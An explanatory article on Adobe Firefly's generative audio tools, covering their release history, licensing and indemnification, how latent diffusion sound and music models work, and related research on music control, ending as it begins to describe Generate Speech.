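# Adobe Firefly's AI tools for music, speech and sound effects

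## What Adobe released in August 2026

Adobe Firefly is a generative AI app from Adobe, the American software company that makes Photoshop and the video editor Premiere. It runs in a web browser or on a phone and makes images, video and sound from written descriptions and users' own files. On 20 August 2026 Adobe announced that three audio generators in the app had reached general availability, meaning that Adobe now offered them to all users as finished products. Generate Music composes instrumental tracks, Generate Speech reads a script aloud in a synthetic voice, and Generate Sound Effects makes noises such as thunder or breaking glass. All three had spent between ten months and a little over a year in beta, a public test stage in which features and terms may still change.

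Each tool runs on a separate Adobe model. Generate Music uses the Firefly Music Model and fits a track to a video's length and mood. Generate Speech uses the Firefly Speech Model and lets users control voice, pacing and emotion. Users can also pick a voice from ElevenLabs, a company that specialises in synthetic speech. Generate Sound Effects uses the Firefly Audio Model. In the August announcement, that name refers only to the sound-effects model, not to Adobe's audio models in general.

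Adobe aims the tools at people who need sound for their videos. It lists social media posts, live vlogs, short films, product tutorials and podcast clips as uses, and cites as evidence a Berklee College of Music survey that it supported. Both customers it quotes are online creators. One, Madeline Salazar, makes short videos for brands and says that licensing background music is an ongoing complication of that work. Adobe does not aim the tools at musicians who want to write songs. *Free AI music generator*, its product page for Generate Music, rules out vocals and songwriting and says that visitors need no musical background.

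Adobe promotes the tools mainly as "studio-quality" and "commercially safe", with more emphasis on the second. The Next Web's *Adobe Firefly can now generate music, speech and sound effects* called the feature list unremarkable, since plenty of tools generate music from a prompt, and argued that Adobe was really selling protection from legal trouble. On the same day, Adobe made its Firefly AI Assistant, a chat-based helper still in beta, free to use with a daily limit. Adobe also added Google's Gemini Omni Flash, a model that takes video, audio and images as well as text.

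### Firefly's models and credits

Adobe uses the name Firefly for both an app and the family of models that Adobe trains itself. The models came first, and for a while they were used mostly for images. Adobe (2024) counted 13 billion images between March 2023 and October 2024. The app took its present shape in spring 2025, when Adobe (2025) offered its own models alongside models from Google and OpenAI. A year later, Adobe (2026) advertised more than 30 models in the app.

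A partner model is one made by another company. Among the audio tools, the distinction between Firefly and partner models matters most in Generate Speech, where users choose between Adobe's voices and ElevenLabs' on the same screen. The Next Web pointed out that Adobe's language about commercial safety applies specifically to the Firefly models, so it doesn't cover voiceovers made in Firefly with ElevenLabs voices.

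Adobe meters all of this in generative credits. Subscriptions include a monthly allocation of credits, and each generation uses some of them, according to Adobe's *Generative credits overview*. Most standard features use one credit per generation, and premium features such as video use more, according to Adobe's *Generative credits access and use*. While the sound-effects tool was in beta, CGPress reproduced a price list that included it among the premium features at 10 credits per generation, but that rate may have changed.

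### What leaving beta changed

For most users, general availability on 20 August changed less than the term suggests. Anyone with access to Firefly could already try the tools in public beta. Slator's *Adobe Firefly Launches New Feature for Multilingual AI Voiceovers* also reported during the beta that Adobe had cleared the output of Generate Speech for commercial projects.

The functions had not changed much either. In October 2025 the music tool already returned several variations timed to the user's footage, and the speech tool already worked in several languages with adjustable emotion, pacing and emphasis. Users had been able to direct the sound-effects tool with their voices since that summer. In its August post, Adobe did not claim to have improved any of the three models. No Film School likewise reported in *Adobe Firefly Overhauls Its Audio Capabilities With Music, Speech, and Sound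 Effects* that many of the tools were not exactly new but were now officially live for everybody.

The legal standing of the output did change. Adobe offers some customers indemnification, a contractual promise to bear their costs if a third party brings a legal claim over something they generated, but this did not cover beta features. In a thread on Adobe's user forum, *Many features still in Beta?* (2024), a customer considering Firefly for paid work quoted the company's rule that businesses could use beta output, "but they aren't eligible for indemnification while in beta". The customer took this to mean that businesses could use the material but could also be sued for it, which is roughly correct.

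That thread was about images, and it predates the audio tools by more than a year. Adobe probably applied the same rule to audio, since the wording covered beta features in general. If so, a freelancer who sold a client a video with a generated soundtrack in the spring of 2026 had no indemnification from Adobe. The end of the beta removed that obstacle, but indemnification still depends on other conditions.

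### From prototype to product

By then, Adobe had been publicly showing generated audio for two and a half years. In February 2024, it previewed Project Music GenAI Control, an early experiment from its research division that generated music from a text prompt and let the user edit the result in detail (Adobe, 2024). Nicholas Bryan, one of the scientists who built it, had in mind broadcasters and podcasters who need audio of "just the right mood, tone, and length". Generate Music has a similar purpose.

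Adobe then demonstrated Project Super Sonic, a prototype that generated sound effects for video, at its yearly Adobe MAX conference in October 2024. Adobe uses such demonstrations to try out ideas in front of an audience, and some never become products.

This one had a successor within a year. PetaPixel's *You Can Create Video Sound Effects Using Your Voice in Adobe Firefly* described a newly launched web tool in June 2025. A user typed a description or recorded a sound, dragged the resulting effect into place under a video, and downloaded a WAV file or the finished MP4. Adobe's announcement, *Firefly adds new video capabilities, industry leading AI models*, came out on 17 July and labelled the tool a beta. Because the two accounts are several weeks apart, the start of the beta can be dated only to about the summer of 2025. On 30 September, the generator also reached phones and tablets in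 a new version of Premiere, which MacRumors' *Adobe Launches Premiere for iPhone and iPad* (2025) covered.

At the next MAX, on 28 October 2025, Adobe released its music and speech tools, Generate Soundtrack and Generate Speech, as public betas and added the partner model ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 for voiceovers (Adobe, 2025). Adobe Research developed both tools with the company's product teams. People had already been generating sound effects in Firefly for months before the conference. Some later coverage omits this. RedShark News' *Adobe Firefly's AI audio tools go live*, for instance, traces all of the August tools, not just music and speech, to previews at the 2025 conference.

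Adobe then renamed Generate Soundtrack. The product page still used the old name in January 2026, but by 7 August Adobe's help page, *Generate music*, used the new one, about two weeks before the official release.

### Was the Firefly Music Model new?

Adobe renamed its Generate Soundtrack tool, but it is unclear whether the underlying model also changed. In October 2025, Adobe attributed the tool to the "Firefly Audio Model". In August 2026, it attributed the renamed tool to the Firefly Music Model and used "Firefly Audio Model" for sound effects. Either Adobe built a new music model in between, or it gave a separate name to something that already existed.

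The second explanation is more likely. The Letter Two's *Adobe Firefly Adds AI-Powered Soundtrack and Speech Generation* (2025) quotes Alexandru Costin, then Adobe's vice president of generative AI, referring to "the Generate Soundtrack application and model" at a press briefing before the October 2025 launch. He called it Adobe's first model for instrumental soundtracks, which would be an odd way to describe the sound-effects model, public since the summer. Adobe's January 2026 product page, *AI music generator*, also supports this explanation, since it still uses the tool's old name but already refers to "Firefly's generative music model". Adobe also tends to say clearly when a model is new. The October 2025 release calls Firefly Image Model 5 new several times, but the August 2026 post never describes the Music Model that way.

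Judging from the wording, a distinct music model was probably in service from October 2025, and "Firefly Audio Model" was at first a loose label for more than one system. Adobe could have retrained or replaced the music model during the ten-month beta without renaming it, and the company has not made clear whether it did. A test of Generate Soundtrack from late 2025 therefore may not describe the music that Generate Music produces now.

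### Changes since the release

Most of the later news concerns Premiere, the editing program many professionals use, rather than the Firefly app. *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* (Subramaniam, 2026) introduced Adobe's Generative Media tool on 8 September. An editor marks a stretch of the timeline, describes what should go there, and gets a clip in place without leaving the project. The tool generates sound effects, with the same option of guiding them by voice, and music, with controls for tempo and looping.

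It also includes Generate Soundscape, which was not part of the August release. This tool analyses up to 15 seconds of video and produces layers of background ambience and effects timed to the pictures. Adobe presents the result as a rough sketch for the editor to build on. Subramaniam's list does not include speech.

In that list, Generate Music has a beta label and Generate Sound Effects does not. Less than three weeks earlier, Adobe had announced that the tool of the same name, Generate Music, was out of beta in the Firefly app. A beta label therefore applies to a feature in a particular program, and an editor who relies on the end of the beta has to check which program the track came from.

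Adobe began rolling the tool out more widely, to Creative Cloud subscribers, on 10 November, according to CoRRiENTE's *「Adobe Premiere」新カラーモードとAI音声分離機能を追加* (2026), a Japanese report on that year's MAX. The report lists music, ambience and sound effects among the things the tool can generate. It labels several other Premiere features as betas but not this one, though it doesn't address the music generator's status separately. It also says that typing instructions to the AI assistant now built into Premiere uses no credits, but any video or sound generated as a result may use them, depending on the model and the subscription.

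A week earlier, the mobile version of Premiere had gained another source of background music. Sarwar (2026), in *Adobe Premiere mobile app is getting licensed music from Universal and Warner*, reported on 3 November that users would be able to browse tracks from the two record companies by genre and length. These are existing licensed recordings and involve no Firefly model. Adobe evidently does not expect generated music to meet all its customers' needs.

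The three tools in the Firefly app itself have not changed since. Adobe (2026) devoted its Firefly news at MAX to the assistant, a new design workspace, and video and image editing. The company's running list of new features, which Adobe updated on 11 November, has no November entry for music, speech or sound effects. It lists Generate Music and Generate Speech under October because it combines the older months into one. The version Adobe posted on 18 September lists both under August.

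## How a model turns a description into sound

Adobe has published almost nothing about the design of its three audio models. When it named them in August, it did not give the architecture, size or training method of any of them. It lists languages and controls for the Firefly Speech Model, and Adobe Research adds only that the music tool learned from licensed data. Adobe comes closest to a technical explanation on its product page for sound effects, where it compares the generator to "a virtual synthesizer" that builds new sounds instead of sampling existing ones. That description rules out a tool that pastes library clips together, but it would fit almost any generative model.

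Adobe discloses more about its video model than about its audio models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form that European Union law requires, covers Firefly Video Model 2, which came out on the same day as the finished audio tools. The form lists more than a billion images and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video as training data. It doesn't cover audio, and Adobe does not appear to have published a form for any of the three audio models.

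The company's researchers have been more open about their experiments. According to the Adobe Research staff profile *Oriol Nieto*, Nieto transferred sound-effects technology to Firefly. Nieto (2025) explained a method called latent diffusion to an academic audience in *GenAI for Sound Design*. Flores Garcia, Nieto and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sketch2Sound* that Adobe had built their technique for steering sounds by voice into the Generate Sound Effects beta. None of these sources establishes which underlying model Adobe used, how large it is, or whether Adobe replaced it before August 2026.

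In latent diffusion, a model generates a compressed representation of sound by removing noise in steps, then decodes the result into audio. The technique is well documented. *Woosh* (Hadjeres, Ferras and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest recent accounts, describing a sound-effects system from Sony's AI research division.

### From samples to latents

Digital audio is a list of numbers. A computer measures the signal from a microphone at regular intervals, and each measurement is a sample. At 48,000 samples a second, for example, five minutes of stereo takes 28.8 million numbers (300 seconds × 48,000 samples × 2 channels). A model that generated these numbers directly would have to keep the sound consistent from start to finish across 14.4 million points in time. Many current generators are transformers, networks that compare every position in a sequence with every other, so doubling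 the length quadruples the comparisons.

Developers therefore compress the audio first. They train a codec, which has an encoder that shrinks the audio and a decoder that rebuilds it. The compressed version, called a latent, is still a sequence in time, but it has far fewer positions, and each position (a frame) holds a list of numbers instead of a single number. Nieto gave typical rates of about 48,000 samples a second before compression and about 40 frames a second after it.

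Woosh's codec produces 100 frames a second, with 128 numbers in each. It handles only mono, so a stereo recording would have to go through it one channel at a time. Five minutes of one channel shrinks from 14.4 million samples to 30,000 frames, a sequence 480 times shorter. The saving in raw numbers is much smaller. Those frames hold 3.84 million numbers, so the codec has reduced the count by a factor of only 3.75. Most of the benefit comes from the shorter sequence. (The five minutes are only for illustration, since Woosh's generator trained on five-second clips, which take up 500 frames each.)

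Other codecs compress audio more. The codec in Stable Audio Open, an openly available generator, produces 21.5 frames a second with 64 numbers in each. Five minutes of audio would take 6,450 frames, or about 413,000 numbers.

Compression limits the detail in generated sound, because the generator can't produce anything the decoder can't rebuild. Hadjeres and colleagues trained their codec on one-second clips, penalising differences between the original and the rebuilt sound at seven time scales. They also trained eight other networks to tell real audio from rebuilt audio, and rewarded the codec when those networks classified its output as real. On one measure of reconstruction error, where lower is better, Woosh's codec scored 0.032 and Stable Audio Open's scored 0.217. Hadjeres and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours Woosh, because they calculate that Stable Audio Open compresses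 audio about nine times as much.

### Connecting words to sounds

A text encoder turns the user's description into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the words in context. The generator uses these vectors each time it removes some noise. Steering a model with an extra input like this is called conditioning.

Some sound generators use a text encoder trained only on language. *EzAudio* (Hai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such generator, developed at Johns Hopkins University and Tencent. Woosh's text encoder also starts from a language model, but its developers trained it further alongside an audio encoder, on batches of 448 captioned recordings. This training moved the vectors for each caption and its own recording closer together and those for mismatched pairs further apart, so the encoder represents "thud" partly by what thuds sound like.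 After this training, the generator needed only the text encoder.

A model can only learn the connections that its captions describe. Many sound collections come with bare tags such as "dog" and "car", which don't record what happened first. Hai and colleagues used AI models to write fuller captions, including some that described the order of events, then scored how well each caption matched its audio and discarded the poor matches. A loose filter kept 580,000 clips and a strict one kept 110,000. They chose a threshold in between, which kept 270,000. The loose filter gave worse results on every measure, while the strict one improved the match between text and sound but made the audio as a whole less realistic.

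Captions can also describe a recording's acoustics. Nieto described an experimental method that measures properties such as loudness, brightness and reverberation in each training recording and adds them to its caption in words. A user can then ask for "very loud" thunder or a "dry" dog bark, because the model was trained on recordings described in those terms. Adobe has not said whether Firefly uses this method.

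### Learning to remove noise

Training starts with a real recording, which the encoder turns into a clean latent, x₀. The computer then fills a second latent of the same shape with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. This is the noise, x₁. Woosh mixes the two in a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

Here t is the noise level, a number between 0 and 1, and xₜ is the mixture at that level. At t = 0 the mixture is the recording, and at t = 1 it is pure noise.

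The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the encoded caption. From these it has to predict x₁ − x₀, the difference between the noise and the recording. This difference is called the velocity, because it is the rate at which the mixture changes as t rises. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖u(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

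In this formula, u is the network's prediction, c is the encoded caption, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Woosh's generator has 337 million of them. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors over every number in the latent. E means the average over many recordings, draws of noise and noise levels.

Predicting the velocity amounts to removing noise, as an example with a single number shows. Suppose the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting t times the velocity from the mixture gives 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8, which is the clean value.

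To generate a new sound, the computer starts from pure noise at t = 1, with no recording underneath, and moves towards t = 0 in small steps of size h:

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ − h · u(xₜ, t, c; θ)

An ordinary model can't produce a good result in one step. At t = 1 the noise doesn't indicate which of many possible thunderclaps to produce, so the prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of all of them, which doesn't sound like a thunderclap. A small step moves the mixture only slightly towards that prediction. The next prediction starts from a mixture that is closer to some thunderclaps than to others, and the range of possibilities narrows with each step until one is left. The decoder then converts the finished latent into a waveform, which software can save as an audio file.

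This version of the method, which mixes in noise along a straight line and trains the model to predict velocity, is called flow matching. Many earlier diffusion models mixed in the noise on a different schedule and predicted the noise itself. The terms overlap in practice. For example, Hadjeres and colleagues call Woosh a latent diffusion model trained with flow matching.

### Making the model follow the prompt

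A model trained this way often follows its prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out the caption for some of the examples, so that the same network learns to make predictions with and without text. During generation they run it both ways at every step and exaggerate the difference. In the form that Hai and colleagues give:

v = v₋ + w · (v₊ − v₋)

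Here v₊ is the velocity the network predicts with the prompt, v₋ is the velocity it predicts with an empty prompt, w is the guidance scale, and v is the velocity the generator uses. The prompt has no effect when w is 0, and the generator uses v₊ unchanged when w is 1. Higher values move v past v₊, further away from v₋. For example, if v₋ is −1.0, v₊ is −1.2 and w is 5, then v is −2.0. The prompt for v₋ is empty by default, but a description of unwanted sounds can replace it, and guidance then pushes the result away from those sounds.

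Overshooting makes the audio match the description more closely but sound less realistic. When Hai and colleagues raised the guidance scale, prompt matching improved and was best at 5, while audio quality declined. They attribute the decline to distorted amplitudes in the waveform. To reduce it, they shrink the guided velocity until its values vary about as much as those of the prompted prediction, then blend the shrunken and original versions. Giving the shrunken version a weight of 0.5 to 0.75 kept most of the prompt matching and limited the loss of quality.

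### Why one prompt gives several results

The starting noise is random, and it determines much of what the prompt leaves open. The prompt "thunder" does not specify how far away the storm is, how long the rumble lasts or when the crack comes. Two runs with the same prompt start from different noise and usually produce different sounds, both of which may fit the description. A service can therefore offer several variations by running the model several times.

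A number called the seed determines the noise. Adobe (2024) told business customers that Firefly has billions of possible seeds, and that two users with the same seed and prompt might receive the same or very similar output. Adobe was describing Firefly in general, before the audio tools existed. If a system draws all its randomness from the seed, a user can keep the seed, change one word of the prompt and hear what that word contributes, although the rest of the sound may also change.

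### Fewer steps through distillation

The standard version of Woosh takes about 70 steps to make a sound. Guidance runs the network twice per step, so each sound requires about 140 evaluations of the network. A faster version, Woosh-DFlow, needs four.

Its makers achieved this by distillation, which means training a new model (the student) to reproduce in a few steps what an existing model (the teacher) does in many. The teacher's velocity is right only for the current instant. A long step in that direction misses wherever the path bends, much as a driver who holds the wheel still will leave a curving road. The student learns the average velocity over a whole stretch of the path instead. If ū is the average between noise level t and a lower level r, a single step covers the distance:

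xᵣ = xₜ − (t − r) · ū

Hadjeres and colleagues first tried to train a model on average velocities from scratch, but this was slow, and learning from the finished teacher worked better. The teacher's predictions already had guidance applied, at scales from 1 to 9, so the student learned the effect of guidance and needs only one evaluation per step. The team also trained a discriminator to distinguish the student's partly denoised latents from real ones, which pushed the student towards more realistic results. During generation, the fast version adds some fresh noise between steps, which provides variety beyond that from the starting noise.

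Distillation also works for music. *Presto! Distilling Steps and Layers for Accelerating Music Generation* (Novack, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that made a music model 10 to 18 times faster by cutting both the number of steps and the computation in each. Adobe has not said whether it distilled any of its own audio models.

### Public recordings and studio libraries

Woosh comes in two editions with the same architecture. The public edition's generator was trained on openly available collections, including about 370,000 clips from the sound-sharing site Freesound. The other edition was trained on professional sound-effects libraries that Sony licensed, which contain about a million clips and 5,500 hours of audio. Sony AI's *Introducing Woosh* (2026) names Pro Sound Effects and BOOM among the suppliers. Anyone can download the public edition for non-commercial use, while Sony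 keeps the licensed edition private but offers access on request.

The team tested both editions on AudioCaps, a public collection of everyday scenes with crowdsourced captions, and on 5,000 studio effects from a commercial library that neither edition was trained on. They compared the results with those of Stable Audio Open and TangoFlux, another open generator. Fréchet distance (FD) measures how much the generated sounds, as a set, differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The CLAP score measures how well each sound matches its caption, so higher is better.

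| System | Network evaluations | FD, AudioCaps | CLAP, AudioCaps | FD, studio effects | CLAP, studio effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Audio Open | 200 | 150.1 | 0.146 | 341.0 | 0.254 |
| TangoFlux | 200 | 131.9 | 0.347 | 378.1 | 0.225 |
| Woosh, public | about 140 | 109.1 | 0.372 | 282.7 | 0.375 |
| Woosh, public, distilled | 4 | 132.1 | 0.323 | 322.5 | 0.309 |
| Woosh, licensed | about 140 | 213.8 | 0.182 | 246.9 | 0.301 |
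| Woosh, licensed, distilled | 4 | 276.2 | 0.154 | 270.9 | 0.257 |

Distillation seems to cause a modest loss of quality, though Hadjeres and colleagues call it negligible. In their tests, the public edition's FD rises by 21% on AudioCaps and 14% on studio effects, and its audio matches the captions less well on both. It still roughly equals TangoFlux's FD on AudioCaps, using four evaluations where TangoFlux needs 200.

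The licensed edition has the best FD on studio effects, about 13% lower than the public edition's, but on everyday scenes its FD is nearly twice as high as the public edition's. Sony AI explains that public recordings tend to capture real places with overlapping noises and loose labels, whereas professional libraries hold isolated sounds with precise technical descriptions. A separate test measured how often the text and audio encoders ranked the right recording for a caption in their top ten. On studio effects, the licensed edition's encoders did so 65.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the public edition's. On AudioCaps, the licensed edition's encoders scored 16.7% and the public edition's scored 54.6%.

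Studio recordings therefore made Woosh better at resembling studio recordings, but even there the public edition matched its captions more closely. The team suspects that the CLAP score is biased, since the model that calculates it learned largely from public audio and captions. That is plausible, but FD, which they treat as the neutral measure, also relies on a pretrained network to represent the sounds. A listening test could have helped settle the matter, but the team did not report one.

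Synchronisation with video is even harder to score. Another version of Woosh also takes video as input, as 24 sets of visual features a second, and generates sound to go with it. On a benchmark of 5,000 clips with text prompts, it had a better FD than MMAudio, a larger model (24.1 against 30.5). MMAudio did better on the automatic synchronisation measure, with an estimated error of 0.40 seconds against Woosh's 0.58. But the same measure gave the original soundtracks an error of 0.63 seconds, which would mean that both models' sound is better synchronised than the real recordings. In a separate test on video-game footage, the measure estimated Woosh's error at around 0.9 seconds, but the team noticed no timing problems when they checked the clips themselves.

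## How Generate Music works

Generate Music gives the user a sentence to edit instead of an empty text box. Purple words in the sentence set the vibe, or mood, blue words set the style, meaning the genre or the instruments, and green words set the purpose, such as a workout or a party. The user can replace these words with others from Adobe's lists or type in adjectives, but the rest of the sentence stays fixed.

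### From upload to download

Uploading a video is optional. If the user uploads one, the tool analyses it and suggests a prompt, which the user can then change, as Adobe's *Generate music for videos* explains. According to Adobe, the analysis covers the clip's audio as well as its pictures. Without a video, the user edits a sample prompt. The remaining settings are the same either way:

| Setting | Choices |
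|---|---|
| Vibe | Tags such as chill, happy, sad, romantic and dark, or the user's own |
| Style | Tags such as pop, rock, lo-fi, jazz, classical and hip hop, or the user's own |
| Purpose | Tags such as workout, study, relaxation, party and sleep, or the user's own |
| Energy | Low, medium or high |
| Tempo | Slow, medium or fast |
| Duration | Five seconds to five minutes |

The energy and tempo settings overlap. Adobe describes high energy as "fast and lively" and slow tempo as "low-paced and calm", so a user who picks both asks for two different speeds. Adobe does not give beats per minute for any tempo level.

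An indicator beside the Generate button shows how many generative credits the request will use. The tool returns four variations. Users who uploaded a video can preview each variation with the footage and download the video with the chosen track added, in the same format they uploaded (MOV or MP4). Users who started without a video get a WAV file.

The tool makes only instrumental music and accepts text prompts only in English. On a phone or tablet, an uploaded video must be a MOV or MP4 file under 100 MB and no longer than five minutes. The size limit will often matter more than the time limit, because a five-minute file under 100 MB has to average less than about 2.7 megabits a second, which is low for high-resolution footage.

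Adobe's current product page gives a maximum length of five minutes for the music itself. Older reviews give a shorter limit, such as the 60 seconds The Letter Two reported when the tool entered beta in October 2025.

### A 40-second product video

Suppose a small company has a 40-second video advertising a desk lamp. It uploads the file, and the tool suggests a dreamy electronic track. The company wants something warmer, so it changes the vibe to "chill" and the style to "lo-fi". None of Adobe's example purposes suits an advertisement, so the company types "promotional". It sets energy and tempo to medium and keeps the duration, which already matches the video. It gets four 40-second tracks, plays each one with the footage and downloads the best.

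Adobe warns that combining a "calm" vibe with a "heavy metal" style can give unpredictable results, "often favoring one over the other". One variation might be a gentle piece with no metal in it, and another might be all distorted guitars. Adobe doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that few recordings in the training data are both calm and heavy metal.

Generating again would produce four more attempts based on the same contradictory choices. Adobe advises setting the vibe first and then choosing a style that complements it. If the company mainly wanted guitars, it could keep "calm" and ask for acoustic guitar.

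### Does the music follow the cuts?

Adobe says the uploaded video determines the suggested prompt and the default length. An editor would also want to know whether the video sets the timing within the music, so that a drum hit lands on the cut to the finished lamp.

One Adobe statement suggests that Generate Music matches its music to the action in a video. In October 2025, Adobe Research wrote that the tool composes clips that "automatically synchronize with the video". But The Letter Two reported that same month that creators had to align the music with the action manually. In its August 2026 announcement, Adobe promised only tracks "tuned to your video's length and mood", and its help pages don't mention cuts or beats. Adobe Research may have meant only that the music and video start and end together.

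*V2M-Zero* (2026), a paper from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Adobe Research, describes a way to make generated music change when the picture changes. The method starts from an internal Adobe music model with about a billion parameters. For each test video, other AI models transcribed the speech, described sampled frames and condensed the results into a music prompt. The team then generated music from that prompt with and without additional timing information. The results without it give some idea of how well a tool would do with only a prompt and a matching length.

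The timing information was a curve showing how much the picture changes from one frame to the next. An image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and software measures how much consecutive lists differ, so a cut produces a peak in the curve. The team trained the music model on curves computed in the same way from music, where peaks mark beats and other changes, and substituted the video's curve when generating. The team therefore didn't need to train the model on videos paired with their soundtracks, which are harder to license than music and silent video separately.

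The test used 115 clips from public-domain films, each about 30 seconds long. A cut counted as a hit if a beat fell within a tenth of a second of it. The model hit 35% of cuts with the text prompt alone and 61% with the curve.

The lower figure is about what chance would produce. At 105 beats per minute, beats are 0.57 seconds apart, so a 0.2-second window around each one covers 35% of the track. If the lamp video had ten cuts, three or four would probably land near a beat by luck. Even those might not sound deliberate, because the measure counts any beat, including one in the middle of an unchanging rhythm.

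Adding the curve improved the timing but raised the Fréchet distance from real music, where lower is better, from 3.63 to 4.95. Listeners still preferred the version with the curve to six competing systems, choosing its synchronisation 63% of the time on average. It missed 39% of the cuts in the film test. *Video Echoed in Music* (2025), a paper on a different system, explains that any such method can be expected to miss some cuts because they don't usually keep the regular spacing that beats hold for long stretches.

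Adobe has not said that Firefly uses the *V2M-Zero* method, and the available evidence suggests that Generate Music doesn't align music with cuts. An editor who needs a beat at a particular moment will probably have to move the cut or the music. Moving the music requires a separate audio file. Adobe lists WAV export on its product page but mentions only the combined file in its instructions for uploaded videos. If no WAV option appears, the editor can start again without a video and set the duration to 40 seconds.

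### The prototype offered finer control

Project Music GenAI Control, the prototype that Adobe previewed in February 2024, generated music from a text prompt such as "happy dance". Users could then edit the result with what Nicholas Bryan, one of the prototype's creators, called "pixel-level control for music". They could make the track follow a reference melody, change its tempo and structure, or choose where its intensity rose and fell. They could also extend a clip, remix one section or create a seamless loop.

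Adobe named six university collaborators on the prototype, three from Carnegie Mellon University and three from the University of California, San Diego. All six had recently written papers with Bryan on controlling music models. The prototype's features closely match what those papers describe, although Adobe's announcement doesn't mention the papers.

*Music ControlNet* (Wu, Donahue and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Carnegie Mellon, added controls for melody, loudness and rhythm to a small diffusion model. The researchers copied half of the trained network to make an extra branch, which receives the control curves and feeds its output back into the original. Software extracted the curves from the training music, so nobody had to label it by hand. Because the researchers also hid parts of the curves during training, a user can specify two seconds of melody and let the model generate the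 rest.

The generated notes matched the target melody 58.3% of the time with a melody control, up from 8.5% without one. The model followed melodies 49% more faithfully than MusicGen, which has 35 times as many parameters. Simple controls of the kind a user might draw or play raised melody accuracy to 78.2%, but Wu and colleagues found that the music was often less interesting. For example, the model might play the requested tune on one instrument over a single chord.

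The rhythm control would have been useful for the lamp video, since Wu and colleagues designed it partly so that creators could place beats on scene cuts. But their model was far from a finished product. It had 41 million parameters, they trained it on six-second clips, and background noise increased noticeably when they generated longer pieces.

### Controlling music through the starting noise

The San Diego group found a way to add controls without retraining the model at all. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, searched for the starting noise that produces the music the user wants:

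x₁* = arg min L(f(x₀), y)

Here x₁ is the starting noise and x₀ is the music the model makes from it. The function f measures a feature of that music, such as its loudness over time. The user's target for that feature is y, and L is the mismatch between the measured feature and the target. The best starting noise, x₁*, is the one that gives the smallest mismatch.

The computer generates a clip, measures the mismatch and works out how each number in the noise affected that mismatch. It then adjusts the noise and tries again, up to 70 times for loudness. The same procedure works for any feature that software can measure in a suitable mathematical form. Novack and colleagues used it to control melody and musical structure, and to extend clips, fill gaps and make loops.

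DITTO matched the target melody 82.6% of the time, about the same as Music ControlNet's 81.4% in the same test. It followed the requested loudness much more closely, with a squared error of 4.8, compared with 38.4 for Music ControlNet and 40.8 for the uncontrolled model. Wu and colleagues had reported a strong correlation between requested and generated loudness for Music ControlNet. Both results can be true, because a track can rise and fall in the right places and still be too loud or too quiet throughout. In a listening test with 15 people, DITTO won 65% of comparisons with Music ControlNet on loudness-controlled music and 48% on melody-controlled music.

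DITTO took more than two minutes to generate about six seconds of music, because it made 70 attempts at 1.86 seconds each. *DITTO-2* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024) made the process 10 to 20 times faster. It distilled the model to produce a rough clip in one step, used those rough clips to search for the noise, and ran extra steps only for the final version. This made controlled generation faster than real time.

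### How Presto reduced the waiting time

Presto, the same group's later method, speeds up ordinary generation from a prompt. The original model needed 80 evaluations of its network and took just over four seconds to make a 32-second clip. Novack and colleagues distilled it so that it needed only four evaluations. They also trained it to skip some of its layers in the early, noisy stages, when there is little fine detail to work on.

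Most of the gain came from using fewer evaluations, which alone made mono generation about 15 times faster. Skipping layers raised this to 18 times. A mono clip then took 0.23 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor and a stereo clip took 0.435 seconds. Stereo generation became only 10 times faster because a separate program takes about 0.2 seconds to convert the mono output to stereo. Presto was also 15 times faster than Stable Audio Open, and 16 listeners rated its music above that of both Stable Audio Open and the original model.

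At that speed, four variations of a short track would take a couple of seconds, even if generated one after another. But Presto depends on specialised hardware to run this fast. On a server's ordinary processor, it took 43 seconds to make 32 seconds of mono audio.

### Is any of this research in the product?

Adobe Research helped develop Generate Music. Bryan, a co-author of all four papers, gives his position as Head of Music AI at Adobe Research in *The Grand Design Challenge for Music GenAI* (2026). But Adobe's announcements and help pages for the tool don't mention Music ControlNet, DITTO or Presto.

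The documented tool lacks the finer controls. A user can't supply a melody or draw a loudness curve, and the energy setting applies to the whole track. Only looping has returned, in the version of Generate Music that Adobe added to Premiere in September 2026. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists control over time, targeted edits and work on separate instrument tracks as requirements for production use. Generate Music is basic by that standard, though people who only need background music for a video may not miss these features.

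Presto is harder to rule out, because users can't see how many steps a model takes. Novack and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not plan to release their model, citing concern that such systems might compete with musicians. *V2M-Zero* describes its internal model as similar to Presto's, which shows that the lab kept building on the work. The model in *V2M-Zero* ran 96 steps per track, so it evidently didn't use Presto's method for reducing steps.

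The closest match to the product is a study of prompts, *It's more of a vibe I'm going for* (Hammad, Fraser and colleagues, 2025). It addresses the problem that video creators often aren't music experts and struggle to describe the music they want. According to Adobe Research's *When the Music Fits*, the study explored "vibe-based" prompt suggestions and structured ways to refine the results. *V2M-Zero* used the study's method for turning a video into a music prompt. Generate Music also suggests a prompt from the video and lets the user refine it by vibe, so the study probably influenced its design, but Adobe has not confirmed this.

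## How Generate Speech works

Suppose the company with the desk lamp also uses Generate Speech to make a voiceover, with a script that includes the sentence "I read by this lamp every night." The sentence makes sense whether "read" rhymes with "need" or with "bed". The company means a present habit, so it has to make sure the voice rhymes "read" with "need".

### From script to audio file

The user first picks a model, either Adobe's own Firefly Speech Model or ElevenLabs Multilingual v2, and then a voice from that model's list. Adobe labels its voices by age and gender, such as "senior man" for Patrick and "non-binary young adult" for Erin. A button plays a sample of each voice.

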